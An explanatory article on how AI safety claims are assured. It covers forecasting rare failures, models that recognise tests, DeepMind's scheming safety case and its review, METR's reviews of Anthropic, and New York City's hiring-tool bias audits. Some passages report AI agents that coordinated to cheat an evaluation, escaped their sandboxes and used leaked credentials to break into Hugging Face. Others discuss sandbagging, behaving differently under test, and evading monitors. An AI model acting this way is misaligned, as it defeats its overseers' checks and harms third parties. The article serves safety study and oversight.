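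When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. Where the researchers could compare the two methods, the forecasts were right 92% of the time and OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts were right 54% of the time. However, for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change. The worst forecast predicted that a type of cheating called "calculator hacking" would occur 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but it occurred 35.2 times. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments, which OpenAI may be able to fix. The study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent, so it provides little evidence about those uses.

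Developers usually update models after release, and even a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. If a developer finds a failure, fixes it and then runs 10,000 clean trials, only those 10,000 count directly towards the bound for the new version. Adding a tool can matter more than changing the model. For example, a chatbot that gives bad advice about deleting files does limited harm until it has access to a company's computers.

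Finally, testers may fail to bring out what a model can do. If a model fails at a hacking task 300 times, the result applies only to the instructions, tools and computing power that the testers gave it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that much recent progress has come from improvements after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power to work out an answer. A test of dangerous abilities can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the model, because somebody else may later get better results from it.

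### When models recognise a test

A larger sample doesn't help much if a model behaves differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. Some models can change their behaviour depending on whether they are being tested, according to a press release about the report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

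Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 real uses and at the same rate in tests it doesn't recognise, but never fails in tests it does recognise. Its overall failure rate in tests will then be lower than in real use, and the gap will grow with the share of tests it recognises.

| Share of 30,000 trials that the model recognises | Trials that still count | Expected failures | Chance of a clean result |
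|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 300 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 30 | 0.03 | 97% |

The test would probably still expose the problem if the model recognised 90% of the trials as tests. But if it recognised 99.9%, the developer would almost certainly see no failures and conclude that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000, when it was really ten times higher. If testers knew how many trials the model recognised, they could correct the bound by excluding them. But they can detect recognition only when it leaves some sign, such as a remark in the model's written reasoning. The most dangerous scenarios may also be the easiest to recognise, because testers have to invent them.

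Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognizing a test about as rarely in their realistic simulated conversations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. That makes their forecasts more believable for ordinary conversations, but it doesn't solve the problem for rare emergencies or attempted weapons attacks, since few real conversations contain them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

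In July 2026, an evaluation at OpenAI harmed another company. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a very persistent research model that it never intended to release. It used ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

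Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the independent evaluator METR, reports that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages through a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI reports that its agents reached the internet, found login details that people had accidentally made public, and used them to get into Hugging Face's live systems, where they downloaded four private code repositories.

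The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The second explanation fits the evidence better, because within hours the agents had worked out how to produce any flag. They held back from using this method because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag.

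OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the employees on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI shut down the compromised software store on 5 July, made some repairs and restarted the evaluations two days later. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 10 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's ignorance of the attack among the main findings.

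The incident also shows how trials meant to be independent can affect one another. OpenAI meant each agent's run to be separate, but one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did. Testing one agent at a time, for however long, would not have shown how 1,200 agents would behave together.

The released products may be much safer than the agents in the evaluation. In OpenAI's later experiments, adding the instructions and software that it uses in ChatGPT could reduce attacks on infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring for customers, but those safeguards didn't protect Hugging Face, because the agents in the evaluation ran without them.

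A rule that applies only before public release would not have covered the research model. Developers therefore also need assurance for internal use, starting with the claim that a sandbox can contain the model. For the most capable models, an outsider should probably check that claim before a dangerous test begins. OpenAI does not seem to be an isolated case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and independent researchers to investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' investigations.

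METR's own investigation had serious limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on events between 7 and 13 July, and couldn't run the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also relied heavily on AI to read the records. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that one of the models used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. These limits matter more for why the behaviour arose, which was outside the investigation's scope, than for whether the agents coordinated, since the investigators had the agents' messages.

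### What other evidence can add

**Staged release** gives a developer evidence from real users while fewer people are at risk. If 10,000 people each use a model ten times a day for 30 days without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 1 in a million uses. But early users may be unusually careful, and a company's trusted partners probably include few criminals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) adds that a small trial can miss failures even if its users are typical, because the full release involves many more uses. A staged release therefore can't rule out in advance later failures that are too rare to appear among the first users.

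**Monitoring after release** can measure the actual failure rate and show whether the forecasts were right. It can also catch new uses that nobody tested, but it finds failures only after they happen. If a model produced 100,000 dangerous answers a day and the developer withdrew it after an hour, people would have received about 4,000 of them. That number might be acceptable for rude replies, but not for instructions that help someone make a biological weapon. Monitoring also depends on people acting on what they see, which OpenAI's staff didn't do in June.

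**Deeper access for testers** helps them find out why a test found no problems. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. An outsider who sees only the final answers can do little of this. But even full access can't let testers guarantee safe behaviour in new situations. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers often can't trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that nobody can yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

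**Combining different kinds of evidence** can support a stronger claim than testing alone, which is one purpose of a safety case, but Littlewood and Strigini think the gain is usually modest. Suppose a developer's last eight models all met their safety target and testers knew nothing else. With n = 8, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), would give the next model a 90% chance of meeting its target. That is useful evidence, but far too weak for a catastrophic risk. The formula also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, which is least likely when its abilities have grown quickly.

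Safeguards can also share a weakness. Suppose a model has two filters, and each misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one request in a million. But if all the mistakes occur on the most confusing 1% of requests, where each filter independently misses one in ten, both would miss 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate expected if the mistakes were independent across all requests, yet each filter would still miss 1 in 1,000 overall, so testing them separately wouldn't reveal the difference. To support the claim of one in a million by testing alone, the developer would need to try about three million dangerous requests, with none getting past both filters.

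## A safety case from Google DeepMind and its outside review

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company, even if the model had goals nobody intended. Six outside reviewers later spent three months looking for flaws in the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) report that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model was bad at the tasks DeepMind set. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked dangerous abilities in real use.

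### The parts of a safety case

A safety case makes a top-level claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Its authors divide this claim into sub-claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. At every step, they explain why the sub-claims, if true, establish the claim above them.

Suppose the top claim is that a jet engine is safe enough to power a certain airliner. One sub-claim might be that the engine won't break apart if it sucks in a bird. The evidence would be tests in which engineers fire dead birds into a running engine, and the reasoning would be an explanation of why those birds are as big and as fast as the ones near real airports. The engineers also have to argue that the sub-claims cover every serious way the engine could fail, because otherwise it could pass every test and then fail in a way nobody had listed.

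Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Aviation and other dangerous industries adopted them later, and British law required them of railway operators from 1994. They suit regulators who set a goal and leave operators to argue how they have met it, instead of prescribing every piece of equipment.

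Safety cases spread to frontier AI in 2024, when two papers proposed them for the most capable models and the British government's AI institute made them a research priority. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies. Other researchers use the same structure to argue that a system is ethical, as the next section explains.

### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind was concerned with scheming, which means that a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It argues that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm:

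- **Stealth**, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans.
- **Situational awareness**, at least at a basic level. This includes knowing facts about itself and its surroundings, and using them to get things done.

DeepMind then argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If a model needs both to cause severe harm by scheming, it can't do so when it lacks either. This approach is attractive because DeepMind doesn't have to prove that the model has good goals, which is much harder.

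| Sub-claim | DeepMind's support |
|---|---|
| Severe harm requires the stealth of the most skilled humans | Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and AI will get similar oversight |
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | Expert consensus, with two papers cited |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that much stealth | It did worse than humans on five kinds of test |
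| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that much awareness | It did badly on eleven tasks |

In one stealth test, the model had to find an opportunity to do something forbidden, do it, and remove the traces. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that an automated monitor would miss it. A third tested whether it could steer a person towards a bad decision without the person noticing. In most of the awareness tasks, the model had to infer that it could finish a job only by changing a configuration file.

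DeepMind also listed reasons to doubt its own argument, which is still unusual in the industry. For example, a model might write code too complex for any reviewer to understand, and would then need little stealth. DeepMind called these doubts important but expected the case to hold in the near future.

### How the reviewers tested it

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021. Under its demanding standard, an argument must leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Bloomfield also co-wrote the review. His involvement probably helped a team that included newcomers to safety cases, but it means the review isn't an independent test of the method.

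Each reviewer first read the case alone, so that they wouldn't influence one another. Two of them then went through every step of the argument and checked whether the sub-claims, if true, would be enough to establish the claim above them. The method requires the authors to justify each step, for instance by arguing that the sub-claims are complete and don't interfere with one another. It also requires an explanation of why a piece of evidence supports a claim, but DeepMind had attached its test results directly to the claims without one.

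The reviewers recorded each specific doubt as a defeater and linked it to the step it challenged. If a developer can't answer a defeater with new evidence or a narrower claim, it has to estimate the resulting risk and explain why that risk is tolerable. DeepMind did neither for the doubts it had listed.

The reviewers weighed each test result by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model lacks some ability, and then sees it fail a test. If a model without the ability would fail 90% of the time and a model with it 30% of the time, the reviewer's confidence that the model lacks the ability should rise to 75%. If the test is so awkward that even a capable model would fail 60% of the time, confidence should rise only to 60%. If a capable model would deliberately fail as often as an incapable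 one fails, the result should not change the reviewer's confidence at all.

The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. They challenged DeepMind's reliance on tests, its reliance on human oversight, and the lack of any argument about how the company manages safety.

### Which steps held

Barrett and colleagues rated the evidence for each claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro in words.

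| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model did worse than humans on those tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak |
| The model failed the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tasks lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks enough awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

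The evidence supports the claim less well for real use than for the tests. One reason is that nine of the eleven awareness tasks relied on the same trick with a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim much support. In the test of influencing decisions, models swayed people without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which does little to show that they lack stealth.

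Another reason is that DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself. Once deployed, a model may also have memory, access to tools, and software that gives it background information and breaks a job into steps. The reviewers sketched a deployed system with eleven components, and the tests covered one of them. A model that can't work out where it is running may still learn this from its instructions.

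The hardest doubt to answer is that the model might have failed the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. As the previous section explained, a model that recognises a test can behave differently in it. A model with the awareness and stealth that DeepMind was looking for would have the means and a motive to hide them. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but, according to the reviewers, took no measures to rule it out. The tests alone therefore can't exclude sandbagging in Gemini 2.5 Pro, although that doesn't make it likely.

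### Can an ordinary employee cause severe harm?

DeepMind's case also depends on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Its diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, which has only a short paragraph comparing AI with employees. They offered counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost billions of dollars. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

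These examples are less decisive than they look, because both were accidents and DeepMind was mainly thinking of sabotage. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion or at least 100 deaths, and Knight Capital's loss also falls below it. A better example is the French bank Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only in an appendix. A trader there, who was not an expert saboteur, concealed bets that led to a loss of about €4.9 billion in 2008.

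The accidents refute the top claim as DeepMind worded it in its diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". That wording doesn't mention scheming. In the text of the paper, DeepMind usually limits the argument to harm through scheming and calls the model "almost certainly" incapable of it. A manager who read only the diagram would believe that DeepMind had shown much more than it had tried to show.

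It was also unclear whether the "internal deployment" DeepMind wrote the case for meant use by its own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on which it meant, because a mistake in a research experiment has very different consequences from a mistake in an Android update.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research. They judged it as if it had supported a real decision, which is a strict standard for a research paper. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field, and praise DeepMind for making the argument explicit enough to criticise.

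### How doubt accumulates

A long argument can be doubtful even when each step is convincing. DeepMind's argument about stealth, taken alone, needs five claims:

1. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm.
2. AI models get at least as much oversight as humans.
3. AI models have no other advantage, such as speed, that would let them manage with less stealth.
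4. The test tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires.
5. Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse on those tasks than the most skilled humans.

Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five claims. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If they aren't independent, the chance can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is lowest when no two claims are ever false together, because the five 5% chances of error then add up to 25%. It reaches 95% when the claims are either all true or all false.

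The number of claims matters more than the overlap in this example. To be 99% sure that all five independent claims are true, the reviewer would need to be about 99.8% sure of each. If the reviewer is 95% sure of each of 20 independent claims, the chance that all are true is 36%. A full safety case for an aircraft has far more than 20 claims.

The 77% is the chance that every claim in the argument is true. The model could be harmless even if one of the claims is false, perhaps because it has no bad goals, so the remaining 23% is not the chance of a disaster.

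DeepMind's argument holds if the model lacks just one of the two abilities, which should reduce doubt. If a reviewer were 90% sure that the model lacked stealth and 90% sure that it lacked awareness, and the doubts were independent, the chance that it lacked at least one would be 99%. But sandbagging would undermine both sets of tests at once. If the doubts coincided completely, the chance would be 90%, no better than with one set of tests.

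The reviewers reject this feature. They argue that a model with either ability alone could cause severe harm. An aware model without stealth might openly persuade staff to relax their oversight, and a stealthy model without awareness might get the information it needs from its instructions. They therefore recommend that DeepMind show the model lacks both abilities. With the same independent figures, the chance that it lacks both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Requiring both abilities to be absent, rather than at least one, raises the doubt from 1% to 19% for the same test results.

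### Whether the percentages mean anything

Barrett and colleagues chose not to publish numerical estimates because, they explain, the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main dispute was also about whether the tests measure the right thing, which more precise arithmetic can't settle. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise useful for their own thinking, but the outputs were not directly useful.

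They were probably right not to publish a figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody has a record of how often similar claims about AI oversight turn out to be true, so if one competent reviewer said 95% and another said 70%, neither could show the other to be wrong. A final figure of 77% would only be the product of five guesses, but it would look like a measurement.

The arithmetic can still show what an argument can't support. The reviewers note that engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a safety case is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the chance of severe harm is 1 in 1,000. This doubt alone contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the target. The exact inputs don't matter much, because with any plausible doubt about the argument, a developer could not honestly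 claim one in a billion.

### What the reviewers recommend

Most of the recommendations concern what a developer should write down before anyone reviews the case. The developer should state which decision the case supports, define the harm it covers, and describe the whole system, including its tools, its memory and the people who oversee it. It should list the hazards and give a target for each risk. Where doubts remain, it should estimate the risk and explain why it accepts that risk.

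The reviewers also want the developer to say when the safety case expires. DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this period to any measurable change in the models. Meanwhile, its engineers were working to improve abilities such as planning, which make a model more useful but could also make it stealthier. The reviewers suggest that events such as a model update or a jump in test scores should trigger a new assessment.

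Outside reviewers should begin by trying to show that the system is unsafe and make their own list of dangers before reading the developer's. The case should name the company as its author rather than individual employees, because people find it uncomfortable to criticise a colleague's work and because the company is responsible for the release. When a company must keep some evidence secret, it should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it.

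The review took about four person-months, spread over three months, with little contact with DeepMind. Closer contact would have saved time. The reviewers say they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. Even so, a three-month review would use up most of the four months that DeepMind expected its case to last. The review appeared in April 2026, almost a year after the case, so it couldn't have influenced the decision to use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

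### When the document replaces safety

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. The resulting document can reassure people without making them any safer.

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a careful one would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire. The people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for about thirty years. They left many hazards unresolved and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The inquiry also criticised the company that was supposed to be the independent adviser.

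Engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues think AI developers could fall into it without meaning to. They argue that work on AI safety cases has borrowed the name of an established practice but left out much of its substance. In aviation, engineers begin the safety case during design and maintain it until the last aircraft retires. They consider an engine safe because of their design decisions, and a bird-strike test confirms only part of that. AI developers usually train the model first, test it for dangerous abilities, and then write a safety argument based on having found none.

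This criticism also weakens the usual argument for AI safety cases, which is that safety cases have succeeded in industries such as nuclear power. If AI developers leave out the methods those industries use, that success is weak evidence that AI safety cases will work.

The comparison with engines is limited because an engineer can calculate from a drawing how much stress a blade will bear, but nobody can reliably predict from a training plan what a frontier model will be able to do. Safety cases for AI will therefore have to rely more on tests. Developers can also record decisions that affect safety, such as removing material about biological weapons from the training data, and use them as evidence alongside test results.

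Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This is a real danger if a company chooses its conclusion first. But someone still has to decide what the evidence justifies, and a written argument lets outsiders see how they decided. The DeepMind reviewers could identify the exact claim that depended on a single paragraph about employees, which they could not have done from test scores alone.

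Defeaters, independent review and regular updates each address part of the Nimrod problem. If a team must record specific doubts, a reader can ask what happened to each one, and thirty years of flying would not answer a doubt about a fuel leak next to a hot pipe. Updates force someone to look again when the system changes. But recording a doubt helps only if somebody has the authority to stop work until it is answered. Appointing an outside reviewer isn't enough either, as the Nimrod's adviser showed, because the reviewer needs time, access and a willingness to say no.

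### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has had far better access to Anthropic than the DeepMind reviewers had to DeepMind. Anthropic publishes risk reports that partly resemble safety cases. The section on misaligned models in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests on eight numbered claims and lists four limitations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

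METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether AI is speeding up AI research enough to be dangerous. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that the report didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had counted one missing answer as a negative. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

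The August report led to a more serious disagreement. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy sets this threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. The threshold is crossed only if the company observes or expects this speed and AI is plausibly the cause.

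In the public version of the August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

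The public wording may have been literally correct, but it hid the most important doubt. The estimate was so close to the threshold, and so uncertain, that nobody could confidently say which side it was on. A safety case should record that as an unresolved defeater, but Anthropic's public report presented the question as settled.

METR also made its own estimate of the speed of progress. From August to October, Anthropic gave it internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that, by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

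Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered, but it warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa.

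Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing methods for faster AI research could itself increase the danger. But it only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors. A government body or a second evaluator could read the same material under a duty of secrecy and report whether it agreed with METR. One way to do this would be for Congress to demand the full report, as Mowshowitz (2026) wants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

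METR had no power to make Anthropic change its report or delay a model. In the week METR published its review, according to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

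## Bias audits in New York City and arguments that a system is ethical

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, forbids employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. A bias audit provides a numerical measure of one part of a company's claim that its tool is ethical, which outsiders otherwise have little way to check. Researchers have also tried to make the whole claim checkable by setting it out as a structured argument, much like a safety case.

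### The impact ratio

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote its detailed rules. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group. The result is the group's impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 280 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men for interviews:

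impact ratio for women = 28% / 40% = 0.70

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a ratio on either side of 0.8 doesn't settle whether an employer has discriminated. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied and may keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. By contrast, Illinois prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to give notice of its use, under amendments in force since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

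New York's auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can show problems that the broader figures miss. In the city's own illustration, a tool that scores "culture fit" gives women a ratio of 0.82, but Asian women only 0.33. The second figure is based on 12 people, three of whom scored above the median. One more score above the median would have raised the ratio to 0.44. Because small groups produce unreliable figures, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In practice, this often excludes the ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The audit doesn't cover age or disability.

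If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss disparities in who the employer selects. Suppose half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. The employer then interviews only the top 100 applicants, 80 men and 20 women. Men's chance of an interview is 8% and women's is 2%, a ratio of 0.25, but the published audit would show no difference.

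### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives the tool's score 50% of the weight, an interview 30% and references 20% therefore needs an audit. Another employer could lease the same tool, give the score and the interview 40% each, and not need an audit as long as the score never overrules another conclusion. The tool might still reject the same people. Applicants can't see the weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

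For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for bias audits and notices to applicants in October and November 2023. They searched as a job seeker would and spent up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law by posting no audit. Some may not have used an automated tool, while others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs or posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Outsiders can count the employers that have complied but not the ones that should have, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". The 5% figure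 for employers that posted audits is therefore not a compliance rate. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so results for restaurants and warehouses may differ.

Employers with bad audit results have a reason not to publish them. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violated the four-fifths rule. Yet almost all of the 386 ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. We would expect this pattern if employers mainly publish good results, but it doesn't prove that they do.

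### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 from 31 organisations. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit reports many ratios. A full audit has 23, three of which equal 1 by definition. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

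Missing data make even the good results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 72 of 200 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. But if another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, women's selection rate would be 72/250, or 28.8%, and the ratio would be 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

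Some audits reveal almost nothing about the employer that posted them. Employers may pool their data with other companies that use the same tool, so a reader often can't tell how many of the applicants applied to that employer. If too little real data exists, the auditor may use test data instead, and at least one audit filled in applicants' scores with a random number function. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no bias influenced its screening features, but the public version did not report how many people were in each group.

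### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

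The department chose the 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had already published audits. Its review therefore could not catch an employer that published nothing, which is probably the easiest way to break the law.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the department's head at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the job and had received few complaints. The shortage of money and expertise is a fair excuse for shallow reviews. But having few complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because rejected applicants rarely know how much a tool's score counted, and those who did complain often reached the wrong office.

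The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to look for violations without first receiving a complaint. *Null Compliance* reports that the department has no legal power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt say that it has the power but rarely uses it. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained money and staff and become more aggressive in its enforcement generally. But if it still waits for complaints about hiring tools, the extra staff will find few of the employers that disclose nothing.

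Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place. That would spare researchers hundreds of hours of searching, but it wouldn't explain why some audits are missing. The city could find that out by also requiring every large employer that believes the law doesn't cover it to file a short statement of which tools it uses and how much weight it gives them. The city could punish a false statement much more easily than a failure to post an audit.

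### What the audit market lacks

Even an employer that wants a good audit may struggle to recognise one. New York's rules require auditors to be independent of the employer and the vendor, but do not require any particular qualification. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that gave tools a "pass" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor gave a failing result.

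Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology identified similar weaknesses in its 2025 roadmap, naming quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the main challenges for third-party assurance. It is unclear what standards auditors should meet, and the national accreditation body has not accredited the existing certifications, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Assurance companies also struggle to hire people, since the work can require knowledge of machine learning, law, ethics and data governance.

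Most employers in New York City lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data or how the tool works. Without this access, an auditor can calculate that the impact ratio for women is 0.70 but may be unable to find out why.

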